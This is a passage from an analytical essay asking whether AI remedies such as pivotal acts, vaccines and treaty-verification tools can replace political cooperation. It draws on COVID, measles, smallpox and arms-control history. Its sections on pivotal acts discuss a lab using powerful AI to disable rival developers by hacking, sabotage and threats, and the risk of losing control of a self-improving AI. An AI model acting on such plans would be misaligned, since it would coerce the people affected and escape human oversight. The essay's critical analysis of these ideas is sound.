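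Few of the dangers in the necessity argument have remedies that would need nobody's agreement. A reader of Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) suggested that a safe AI could make the world more resilient by deploying vaccines, deterring attackers and helping people to compromise. But people have to take a vaccine, deterrence is a form of coercion, and a mediator can only help people who want a settlement. Countries disagree about how much to cool the planet, and stopping a war means thwarting whoever wants to fight it. Asteroids fit best, but by McAleese's figures natural dangers are far too rare to justify hurrying.

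Imposing something on people can also be legitimate. Every criminal law applies to people who reject it, and Bostrom's case for policing covers only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. He adds that people who value their country's sovereignty could reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. But a criminal law gets its authority from procedures that most people accept, and getting that kind of approval for a global police force would take the political work that the defender considers hopeless.

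Without such approval, the defender has to appeal to an emergency, and the people who hold the power decide whether there is one. Bostrom describes a problem with this, which he and his colleagues call the *unilateralist's curse*. If many actors can each take a drastic step alone, even a very unwise step becomes likely, because only one of them has to misjudge the situation. Suppose ten developers could each carry out a pivotal act, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the time has come. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. This can happen even if all ten want the best for humanity.

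### Critch's criticism

Critch thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. He is criticising plans for one AI developer to shut down all the others by force, in which he includes hacking, sabotage, threats and automated media campaigns. A company with such a plan has to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. He expects other institutions to avoid working with the company, and its own staff to suspect each other as it grows. If the company ever gets a powerful system, it will be under pressure to use that system before competitors can respond. Its competitors will learn of the plan from departing employees, fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder.

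Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets every other project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. He denies that the first developer must therefore destroy the others' hardware, because well before AGI a company will probably have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. He favours developing ways to disable computers in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build them.

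Several readers replied that supporters of pivotal acts had considered regulation but were much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions to act. One wrote that it does no good to call something the United Nations' job if you can't get the United Nations to care, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." This is a fair reply to the charge of bad reasoning, but a company that plans to attack its competitors will still frighten them, even if regulation is hopeless. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* likewise treats whether anyone can regulate AI and whether talk of pivotal acts is harmful as separate questions. It suggests testing whether regulation is possible by trying to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, because failure there would do less to turn the AI industry against later rules.

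Another reader thought many supporters would admit that a pivotal act is unlikely to succeed, and would defend it only as more likely to succeed than regulation. The reader wondered whether governments were as slow and incompetent as these supporters assumed. Both sides can state their forecasts consistently, so the dispute then depends on the accuracy test.

In a follow-up, Critch proposed reaching the same result through many institutions. Companies and states would each build part of an "AI immune system", with a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters to shut down rogue AI. He claimed only that trying would be safer than leaving everything to one laboratory, not that humanity would manage the coordination. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence Critch would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn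 all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's plan sounded milder because it was vague.

Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work among many institutions doesn't make everyone consent to it. If countries may opt out, a rogue system can run in one that does, and if they may not, somebody has to force them to take part. Critch's version still has an advantage, because a country that installs emitters on its own territory under its own laws has agreed to much more than one whose computers are destroyed without warning.

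### Rivals who don't wait

Critch was relieved in 2022 that no successful AI company seemed to want a pivotal act. Since then, the idea of winning a commanding lead has become common in discussions of national strategy. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

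The aim of racing is a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Bostrom defines as a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first would secure one. The most advanced AI might overwhelm a rival with today's systems, but not one that is only slightly behind. Rivals can also stay close by stealing. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to withstand the best-resourced states. Military strength may also depend mostly on having many weapons, and factories and robots can't produce those as fast as software improves.

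A leader would also have to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that this would require meeting many demanding technical conditions, because even a weakened retaliation could be disastrous. But deterrence could also fail quickly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, so if AI greatly sped up weapons research, the United States might be unable to fix weaknesses as fast as an adversary found them. This evidence doesn't rule out a decisive lead, but a plan that depends on one would be risky.

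Rivals can react before they know whether the lead would be decisive. Foreign governments may fear that the United States would use its advantage to threaten their countries' survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling". That fear could tempt them to start a conflict while they still had a chance. So a remedy that would need no cooperation once it existed needs a good deal of it while it is being developed, because other states have to refrain from stealing, sabotaging or bombing the project. If a defender argues that states can't cooperate even on climate change but expects them to leave the project alone, that is another case of asymmetric realism unless the defender can explain why they would.

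Rendall and colleagues point out that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project, and that it's hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A project's owner can therefore rely less on other countries' disbelief as the project makes progress.

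Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states don't bid for superintelligence because they expect rivals to sabotage any attempt. This is consistent with Schmidt's view that his country was too disorganised to meet its climate goals, since sabotaging a rival requires much less organisation than rebuilding an energy system. But if the deterrence worked, nobody would get the lead that was supposed to make politics unnecessary.

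Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think threats to attack data centres might buy time but doubt that the effect would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving less to attack, and a state might misjudge what a data centre contains and fire missiles at it. The threats also work only if both sides already believe them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States decide how it would respond to the theft of its models or attacks on its AI infrastructure, and describes the lack of a clear position as a significant gap in US strategy.

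Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, and illustrate this with a table of payoffs. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, because racing is just as good as holding back against a rival who holds back, and better against one who races, so it is never the worse choice. Their conclusion therefore depends on their further claim that deterrence and enforceable agreements can change what a rival does, so the remedy they offer is political.

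### A stronger and riskier AI

Another of Critch's readers described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Unlimited ability of either kind would remove the need for the other, but any realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. The reader added that weaker and less general systems are easier to make safe, so people should use the weakest AI that will do the job. A defender who wants to do without politics altogether has to rely instead on the most powerful AI anyone can build. Critch and Yudkowsky, who agree on little else here, both accept that no AI strong enough for a pivotal act is safe by default.

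A country is most likely to get far ahead of the others if its AI improves itself quickly, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this is also when developers are most likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country has the advantage. Even if developers solved the technical problem of control and the AI obeyed its owners perfectly, it would still give a small group the means to dominate everyone else.

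The earlier invented figures show how much extra risk a defender could accept to avoid needing politics, on the generous assumption that the stronger AI is just as likely to produce a remedy. A remedy that needs no cooperation raises the chance of dealing with the original danger from 20 to 76 per cent. That is a gain of 56 points, compared with 35 for the remedy that needs 30. If an AI catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the original danger, the acceptable risk rises from 3.5 to 5.6 per cent, so removing the last need for cooperation justifies only 2.1 extra percentage points of risk. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

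The result is very different for someone who expects a rival's AI to kill everyone, because extinction caused by the AI that performs the pivotal act would be no worse than the extinction they already expect. With the same figures, humanity has a 20 per cent chance of surviving without the act. If the AI that performs it has a chance *r* of causing extinction itself, the chance of surviving with the act is 0.76 × (1 − *r*). This is above 20 per cent as long as *r* is below about 74 per cent. Someone who expects extinction might therefore reasonably accept a terrible risk, but this reasoning doesn't justify taking the same risk for cheaper energy or new medicines.

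## Vaccines: from design to vaccination

Most people who hope for remedies from AI want things the public would choose to use, and a vaccine against the next pandemic is the usual example. Protecting a population from a new pathogen takes many steps. Before the public can start using a vaccine, someone has to notice the disease and share its genetic sequence or samples, and scientists have to design the vaccine and test it on volunteers. COVID-19 vaccines went through these steps recently, and their history shows how long each one takes and who can delay it.

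### How much time AI could save

A laboratory in Shanghai led by Zhang Yongzhen had the genome of the new coronavirus by 5 January 2020. Zhang published it on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities closed the laboratory the next day. By 13 January the American company Moderna had chosen the design of its vaccine. The vaccine used messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that cause the body's cells to make a piece of the virus. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

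Design therefore took two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and the vaccine's authorisation. An AI that produced the design instantly would have saved those two days, fewer than the six days the genome had already gone unpublished.

AI could be more useful against other diseases than the COVID example suggests, though. Moderna worked so fast because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and had learned how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. Scientists may not have done that work for the next pathogen, especially if it is engineered. They identified HIV in 1983 and still had no vaccine forty years later. AI could make an enormous difference in cases like this, where scientists don't yet know how to make a vaccine.

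There is good evidence that AI can do this kind of work. In 2025 researchers at MIT published VaxSeer, a model that chooses strains for the yearly flu vaccine. In a test on ten past seasons, its choices for H3N2, one of the two main types of influenza A, beat the World Health Organization's in nine. For the other type, H1N1, they did at least as well in six. VaxSeer only chooses flu strains, however, so Marcus's point about specialised systems applies to it. The same year a team led from Stanford had a group of AI agents design 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against the coronavirus. In the laboratory, two of them bound recent variants better than earlier nanobodies had. Nanobodies would make a drug and not a vaccine, but the design problem is similar. AI has improved so much since then that it seems reasonable to assume the design step will soon go ideally.

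Trials are much harder to speed up. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their vaccine on about 43,000 volunteers and had to wait for enough of them to fall ill. The main result was based on 170 cases of COVID, 162 of them in the placebo group. The FDA also wanted at least half the volunteers to have two months of safety follow-up after their last dose, and the two doses were three weeks apart. That comes to nearly three months even if everything else is instant. Amodei's view that two months would have been enough therefore holds only if the regulator accepts less safety data. Accepting less might be the right choice in an emergency, but the regulator would have to make that choice, however good the AI model is.

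Countries bargain over sharing samples. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu in 2007 because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The pandemic agreement that the World Health Organization's members adopted in May 2025 left the terms for exchanging samples for vaccines to a separate annex. A genetic sequence is easier to share than a sample, since one scientist who is willing to get into trouble can post it online, as Zhang did. But somebody first has to look for the disease, and new diseases often appear in places with few laboratories.

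AI can also improve manufacturing. An mRNA factory can switch to a new vaccine with few changes to its equipment, but somebody has to pay for the factory before there is a pandemic to justify it.

### Who got the doses

A nurse gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modelled how many people would have died over the following year without vaccines in 185 countries, excluding China. Using officially reported deaths, they estimate that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths. Because many countries record deaths badly, they also fitted the model to excess deaths, the number above what a normal year would bring. They then estimate that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths, or 63 per cent of the 31.4 million that would have occurred without it.

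To produce these figures, Watson and colleagues assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way without a vaccine, because nobody can predict how their behaviour would have differed. Many governments would surely have kept restrictions in place for longer, so vaccines probably prevented somewhat fewer deaths than estimated, but also a great deal of lockdown. Even if the true number of deaths prevented were much lower, these vaccines would be one of the most successful technical remedies in history, and people used them within a year of their invention.

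Vaccination was very uneven across countries. By December 2021, 69 per cent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, against less than 4 per cent in low-income ones. Based on excess deaths, vaccination prevented about 66 deaths per 10,000 people in the richest group and fewer than 3 in the poorest. Poor countries have younger populations, who were in less danger, but this explains only a small part of the gap, because each dose there still prevented more than half as many deaths as a dose in a rich country.

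Governments had set up COVAX to prevent this. It was meant to get enough doses for 20 per cent of the population of each poorer country by the end of 2021, and the World Health Organization set a higher target of 40 per cent for every country. Many countries missed both targets. Watson and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to supply. Some countries took more than their share of the world's doses, manufacturers didn't deliver what they had contracted to supply, and doses arrived unpredictably and close to their expiry dates. In low-income countries, vaccination would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths (roughly 80,000) if the 20 per cent target had been met, and 111 per cent more (roughly 200,000) if the 40 per cent target had been met.

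All of this is what we would expect if states are selfish. The US government agreed in July 2020 to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine, months before the trial had a result. It did so because it wanted Americans to have them, which required neither a treaty nor generosity. KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity* describes how the United States was giving out second doses in 2021 while hundreds of thousands of people in countries without vaccine factories died waiting for a first.

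As with Horton and Keith's selfish states, the same low opinion of governments predicts both these purchases and the failure of climate treaties. But it gives no reason to expect vaccines to reach everyone, since on that view governments are bad at paying for other people's doses. Paying for them hasn't become easier since. In June 2026 the US government was still in a dispute over $600 million that Congress had voted for Gavi, the international alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, according to CIDRAP's *Quick takes*.

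### Refusal

Many people turned down vaccines even where there were enough doses. *Assessing the impact of Australia’s mass vaccination campaigns* cites an estimate by Jia and colleagues that vaccination could have prevented at least 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated American adults over 15 months starting in mid-2021. By then, any adult in the country could get the vaccine for free. Some of these people had trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, so refusal doesn't account for all of the deaths, but a shortage of doses can't explain many of them.

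The Australian study's own estimate is smaller and far less certain. Fully vaccinating everyone over 50 in New South Wales by late July 2021 would have prevented about 440 of the 3,495 deaths in that age group, with a plausible range from 10 to 890. Australia was short of doses that winter, so the estimate partly reflects delay. The state also went on to vaccinate nearly all its older people, which probably left fewer deaths to prevent. Refusal varies a lot from place to place.

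### Withdrawing support from a working technology

The record of mRNA vaccines has not made their funding secure. In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) awarded Moderna $590 million, on top of an earlier $176 million, largely to develop a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu. The new money would have supported a late-stage trial, according to Fortune (2025). HHS cancelled the award in May. CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna’s candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines* reported that Moderna announced the cancellation together with encouraging early results for the same vaccine.

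In August 2025 HHS went further and began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. A few contracts in their final stages could finish, but the office responsible would start no new mRNA projects. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, was a leading figure in the anti-vaccine movement before his appointment. He said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu", and that the money would go to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate.

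This is partly true, because protection against catching COVID faded within months and new variants evaded it. But the vaccines' main benefit was keeping infected people alive. Watson and colleagues attribute 79 per cent of the deaths prevented to direct protection of vaccinated people, although their total covers every type of COVID vaccine.

Later events were less bleak than the cancellations suggested. Early in 2026 the FDA declined to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine against seasonal flu, but in June the agency's outside advisers backed it unanimously. Alvarado (2026) called this a dramatic turnaround in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*. The FDA then approved it as the first mRNA flu vaccine, as CIDRAP reported in *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval*. By October the bird flu vaccine had reached a late-stage trial with 4,000 people after all, according to Carter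 (2026) in *Moderna advances bird flu trial in Influenza Vaccine Recommendations Over 50*.

A hostile government therefore slowed this technology without stopping it. A treaty would usually have fared worse, because treaties often collapse when their most important member leaves, whereas a company can look for another customer. The case still counts against the idea that a remedy will be adopted because it works. The bird flu vaccine lost its funding just as its results looked good, and Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*, expected public scepticism about mRNA to limit the use of the flu vaccine even after approval.

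### Measles

Measles is a clearer example because its vaccine has existed since the 1960s. Two doses protect nearly everyone who receives them. The United States eliminated the disease in 2000, meaning the virus no longer spread continuously within the country. The United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost that status in November 2026, after the same strain had circulated in each country for at least 12 months.

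CDC's advisory *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026) reports 6,943 confirmed American measles cases in 2026 by 3 December, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025. This is the highest annual total since 1991. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) gives 775 people in hospital and 12 deaths. 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) reports 82 deaths and 58,213 cases across the Americas by mid-November, about four times the number of cases in 2025.

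The fall in vaccination behind this is surprisingly small. In the 2025–26 school year, 92.4 per cent of American kindergartners had had the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, according to CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024), which the agency updated in August 2026. Preventing outbreaks takes about 95 per cent coverage. The real problem is that unvaccinated people tend to live near each other, which the national average doesn't show. One outbreak, largely within a single close-knit community, had spread to 24 states. The share of kindergartners with an exemption from at least one vaccine rose in a year from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent.

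*Measles is no longer considered eliminated in the US and Mexico* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026) reports the government's defence that vaccination was falling for years before this administration and that other countries have outbreaks too. Both claims are true. The government also gave states and cities $100 million for the response, and its health officials now recommend vaccination. Critics said this was too little and too quiet. Meanwhile, President Trump had signed an order limiting childhood vaccinations and splitting the combined shot, according to KSL's *US kindergarten vaccine coverage falls, CDC says*.

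An optimist can fairly point out that the vaccine kept protecting those who had it, even while the United States as a whole failed. About 97 per cent of the American cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose status was unknown. Some of the unvaccinated, such as babies too young for the injection, had no choice. Canada, which lost its own elimination status in 2025, has since stopped the outbreak responsible, so the damage is reversible.

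### Smallpox across the Cold War

The eradication of smallpox is the best evidence that a vaccine can reach everyone who needs it. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1958 and donated huge quantities of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign that the World Health Organization began in 1967. The campaign succeeded within eleven years, while the United States and the Soviet Union were aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at each other.

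Better technology did a lot to make this possible. Freeze-dried vaccine survived for weeks in tropical heat, and a cheap forked needle made it easy to give. The campaign also found that it didn't have to vaccinate everyone. Health workers could look for cases and vaccinate the people around each one, which stopped the virus in places where overall coverage was fairly low. All of these reduced how much cooperation the campaign needed, and the single-dose malaria vaccine that Amodei hopes for would do the same for malaria.

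But Edward Jenner had introduced vaccination in 1796, so for most of the 181 years until the last natural case, people had a vaccine but no worldwide effort to use it. The smallpox campaign was one of the great successes of international politics, so anyone who cites it as evidence for the necessity argument's premise about adoption should also count it when judging what governments can do together. The Soviet Union was secretly producing smallpox as a weapon during the same years, which should temper enthusiasm about that cooperation.

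### How much coverage is enough

The vaccination coverage needed to stop an engineered pandemic depends on how contagious the pathogen is. Suppose one infected person would infect *R* others if nobody were immune. The epidemic shrinks once more than 1 − 1/*R* of the population is immune. If the vaccine prevents infection in a fraction *k* of those who take it, the coverage needed is (1 − 1/*R*)/*k*. For measles, with *R* around 15 and *k* about 0.97, this gives 96 per cent, close to the figure health officials use. For a pathogen with an *R* of 3 and a vaccine that works in 90 per cent of people, it gives 74 per cent. With an *R* of 10 and the same vaccine, it gives 100 per cent, so everyone would have to accept vaccination.

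The vaccine is still useful if vaccination falls short of this. If *v* is the share of people vaccinated, the share still susceptible is *s* = 1 − *kv*. A standard equation then gives the share *x* who eventually catch the disease, *x* = *s*(1 − e^(−*Rx*)). The table shows the results for *k* = 0.9, assuming that everyone who wants the vaccine has it before the pathogen arrives, people mix evenly and nobody changes their behaviour.

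| Share vaccinated | Share infected if *R* is 3 | Share infected if *R* is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 30% | 61% | 73% |
| 50% | 37% | 55% |
| 70% | 7% | 36% |
| 90% | 0% | 15% |

With the less contagious pathogen, vaccinated people also protect their neighbours, and 70 per cent coverage prevents more than 90 per cent of infections. With the more contagious one, almost the only people who avoid infection are those whose own vaccine worked. But in every row where the disease spreads, a vaccinated person is a tenth as likely to catch it as an unvaccinated one. No emissions treaty offers protection that people can get for themselves in this way.

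Whether this is enough depends on the danger. If the pathogen has an *R* of 10 and kills a tenth of the people it infects, about 5.5 per cent of the population would still die with 50 per cent coverage, which would be the worst disaster in modern history. But that coverage would be plenty for somebody mainly worried about human extinction. People might also be much more willing to take a vaccine against a disease that kills one in ten than they were to take one against COVID, although it would be unwise to count on this.

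The table's least realistic assumption is that the vaccine arrives before the disease has spread widely. If a hundred people have a disease and the number doubles every five days, more than a hundred million have it after a hundred days. COVID vaccines took 332 days from the genome to the first injection. Even if AI, faster trials and ready factories cut this by two-thirds, an unchecked pandemic would be nearly everywhere before most people had a dose. Slowing it until then requires closing borders, isolating the sick, wearing masks and staying at home. Weinberg thought technology gives us time to find political solutions, but in a fast pandemic we need political measures to give us time to make and distribute the vaccine.

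### Which steps depend on the politics that is supposed to fail

Hassabis complained that countries wouldn't act together fast enough on climate. Vaccine design avoids this obstacle completely. Trials, approval and purchase in a rich country mostly avoid it too, because one government can arrange them all for its own citizens. The obstacle returns when countries have to share samples or supply people who can't pay. COVAX's members made a collective promise with a deadline and didn't keep it.

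Schmidt, by contrast, thought his own country too disorganised to meet its goals, and that pessimism applies to much more of the process from design to vaccination. A government that can't carry out an energy policy may also cancel a vaccine contract halfway through, as the American government did, or fail to persuade parents to vaccinate their children against measles. Someone who shares Schmidt's view needs a reason to expect better of the same government in a pandemic. Fear might be one, since an epidemic threatens voters much sooner than warming does. Fear was enough to get the vaccines funded in 2020, but it was much less effective at getting people to take them in 2021.

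A defender of AI can therefore believe that treaties never work and still expect a new vaccine to protect most people in rich countries who are willing to take it, if somebody slows the disease until the vaccine is ready. To expect it to protect people in Somalia too, they would have to trust governments more than is consistent with the necessity argument.

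## Verification tools and the treaties they would serve

Unlike a vaccine, which protects the person who takes it even if the neighbours refuse, a tool for verifying an arms treaty does little until countries have agreed to one. Better inspection through AI can therefore reduce the danger of war only if governments want limits on weapons but haven't agreed to them because they fear their rivals would cheat. In that case, it could make a treaty possible.

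Sceptics about treaties usually doubt that states are willing to accept limits on their weapons or enforce them. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile states won't limit weapons they consider critical to their aims, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. That tendency would also make inspection tools less useful, since detecting a violation achieves nothing if nobody responds.

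### What inspection has to achieve

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as inspectors have a good enough chance of catching one while their government still has time to respond. A government could always prove that it was complying by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and this would cost very little compared with an arms race. That makes it puzzling that countries make so few arms agreements.

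Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit arms because inspections reveal too much. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement has to let inspectors see enough to reassure their government. But if they see too much, their government would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement, and sometimes no level of inspection avoids both problems.

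Their model shows how much detection an agreement needs. Suppose a country that secretly tries to build a banned weapon has a chance *f* of finishing it within some short period. If it doesn't finish, inspectors have a chance *d* of catching it. A finished weapon would leave the country better off by *G* than punishment would, the attempt costs *C*, and the benefits it would forfeit by breaking the agreement are worth at most *S*. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the agreement can deter cheating if

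(*f* + *d*(1 − *f*)) × *S* ≥ *f* × *G* − *C*.

The left side is the expected loss of the agreement's benefits, which end if inspectors catch the attempt or the finished weapon reveals it. The right side is the expected gain from trying. With invented values of 50 for *G*, 10 for *S* and 1 for *C*, a detection chance of 33 per cent deters a country with a 10 per cent chance of finishing the weapon in time. If its chance of finishing is 20 per cent, inspectors need a detection chance of 88 per cent to deter it.

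The danger of exposing secrets caps *d*. If any inspection with more than a 60 per cent chance of success would reveal too much, only the slower weapon can be limited.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard and spies could easily follow the work. They never limited aircraft. The same factories could make airliners and bombers, so only inspectors could have told what a country was preparing. Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have discovered how far its military stocks had run down, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

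In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The worst disputes were over his palaces and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons. Recordings of his meetings support Coe and Vaynman's view that he resisted because inspection endangered him. They also think that the 2003 war would have been avoided without that danger, which is probably too strong a claim because he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

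### Satellites and the agreements of 1972

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, and that each allow the other's inspectors onto its territory. The Soviet Union refused. American officials didn't really want the inspections either, since Soviet inspectors might have learned about American warheads.

Eight years later the two countries signed a treaty restricting missile defences and an interim agreement capping the launchers for long-range missiles. Neither provided for inspectors. Reconnaissance satellites had become good enough for each side to count the other's launchers. The satellites could photograph silos but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead of missiles.

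This is the best historical case for the optimist, because a new technology removed the need for a concession that neither side would make. But the missile balance had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind, and by 1972 it had largely caught up. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage together in the missile defence treaty. Neither government's motives here came from satellites. Satellite verification also required some cooperation, since each side had to promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what those satellites were counting.

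By the 1980s both sides had medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. The United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. A more modest plan worked. One Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one that looked much like it, and the Americans devised a sensor that could tell which was leaving the factory without revealing the permitted missile's design. Soviet leaders meanwhile decided that their generals objected to inspection more to hide incompetence than to protect the country. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987. They had still been arguing about inspection after settling how many missiles to eliminate, which is good evidence that inspection was the remaining obstacle.

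### The test ban

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible if inspection reveals nothing of military use. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 nearly meets that condition. It bans all nuclear explosions, and seismometers around the world can detect an underground test without anyone entering the country that conducted it.

The US Senate nevertheless rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Approval needed 67. Opponents said that small tests could escape detection and that the United States might need to test its own ageing weapons again. In 2012 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reported that detection had improved substantially. The international network could by then detect explosions well below one kiloton anywhere in the world, unless the tester took special measures to muffle them.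 (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) The Academies also judged that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing if the work received enough support. The Senate still hasn't approved the treaty.

The treaty bans even tiny explosions, which no network can reliably detect, so opponents can fairly object that some cheating could go unnoticed. The United States accuses China of having resumed testing, and officials from the two countries met quietly about it in 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A country generally learns less from a smaller test, however, so the gain from cheating shrinks as detection improves. Better instruments resolved much of the concern about cheating but had no visible effect on the treaty's prospects in the Senate.

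They may still have helped informally. The United States stopped testing in 1992 and did not resume for decades after the Senate's vote. A country can more easily refrain from testing without a treaty in force when it can tell whether its rivals are refraining too.

### New START

The collapse of New START is harder to blame on poor inspection, because both sides had accepted and used its inspection system. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that it provided for 18 on-site inspections and two data exchanges a year.

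The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused, and in February 2023 it stopped carrying out the treaty's verification measures. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Vladimir Putin would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms talks, conditions that no sensor could have met. Putin also complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack the bomber bases that Americans wanted to inspect, so the war had made inspections more dangerous for Russia as well as less welcome.

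In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, without verification. The United States had some reason to be wary. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American finding that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during 2024. But President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, and when the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, the reason his officials gave for letting it go was that they wanted China included. RFE/RL reported that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior official for arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026".

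The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set out no steps towards limits. That morning Trump had told Fox News that China would want America to cut 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its build-up, and that this was "a hard thing" for him to do. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that these countries, with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results. The most hopeful sign was that Xi Jinping didn't repeat China's usual position that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

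If China became willing to negotiate, inspection could quickly become the main difficulty. A country with a smaller arsenal has more to fear from an inspector who learns where its missiles are. A tool that could count Chinese warheads without revealing where they are would then be valuable, but in 2026 there were no negotiations in which it could be used.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are a more mixed case. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them but has no inspection system. Countries spent years negotiating a protocol to add one, and the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of companies and of the country's biological defence programme. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the officials thought the protocol failed both requirements.

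The technical problem is real. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, explains that the equipment for making a medicine can also make a weapon, so an observer can't immediately tell legitimate research from a hidden weapons programme. Some experts now think true verification is impossible. But after rejecting that protocol, the American government could have worked on a better one. Instead, for more than two decades, it mostly answered other countries' appeals with vague statements, so a lack of will helped keep the technical problem unsolved.

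In September 2025 Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes the convention's meetings that December, where Russia blocked the adoption of an agenda. The United States submitted no paper on the proposal and instead held a lunchtime event, where DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI. When someone asked how to keep confidence in AI verification from eroding, the speakers avoided the question.

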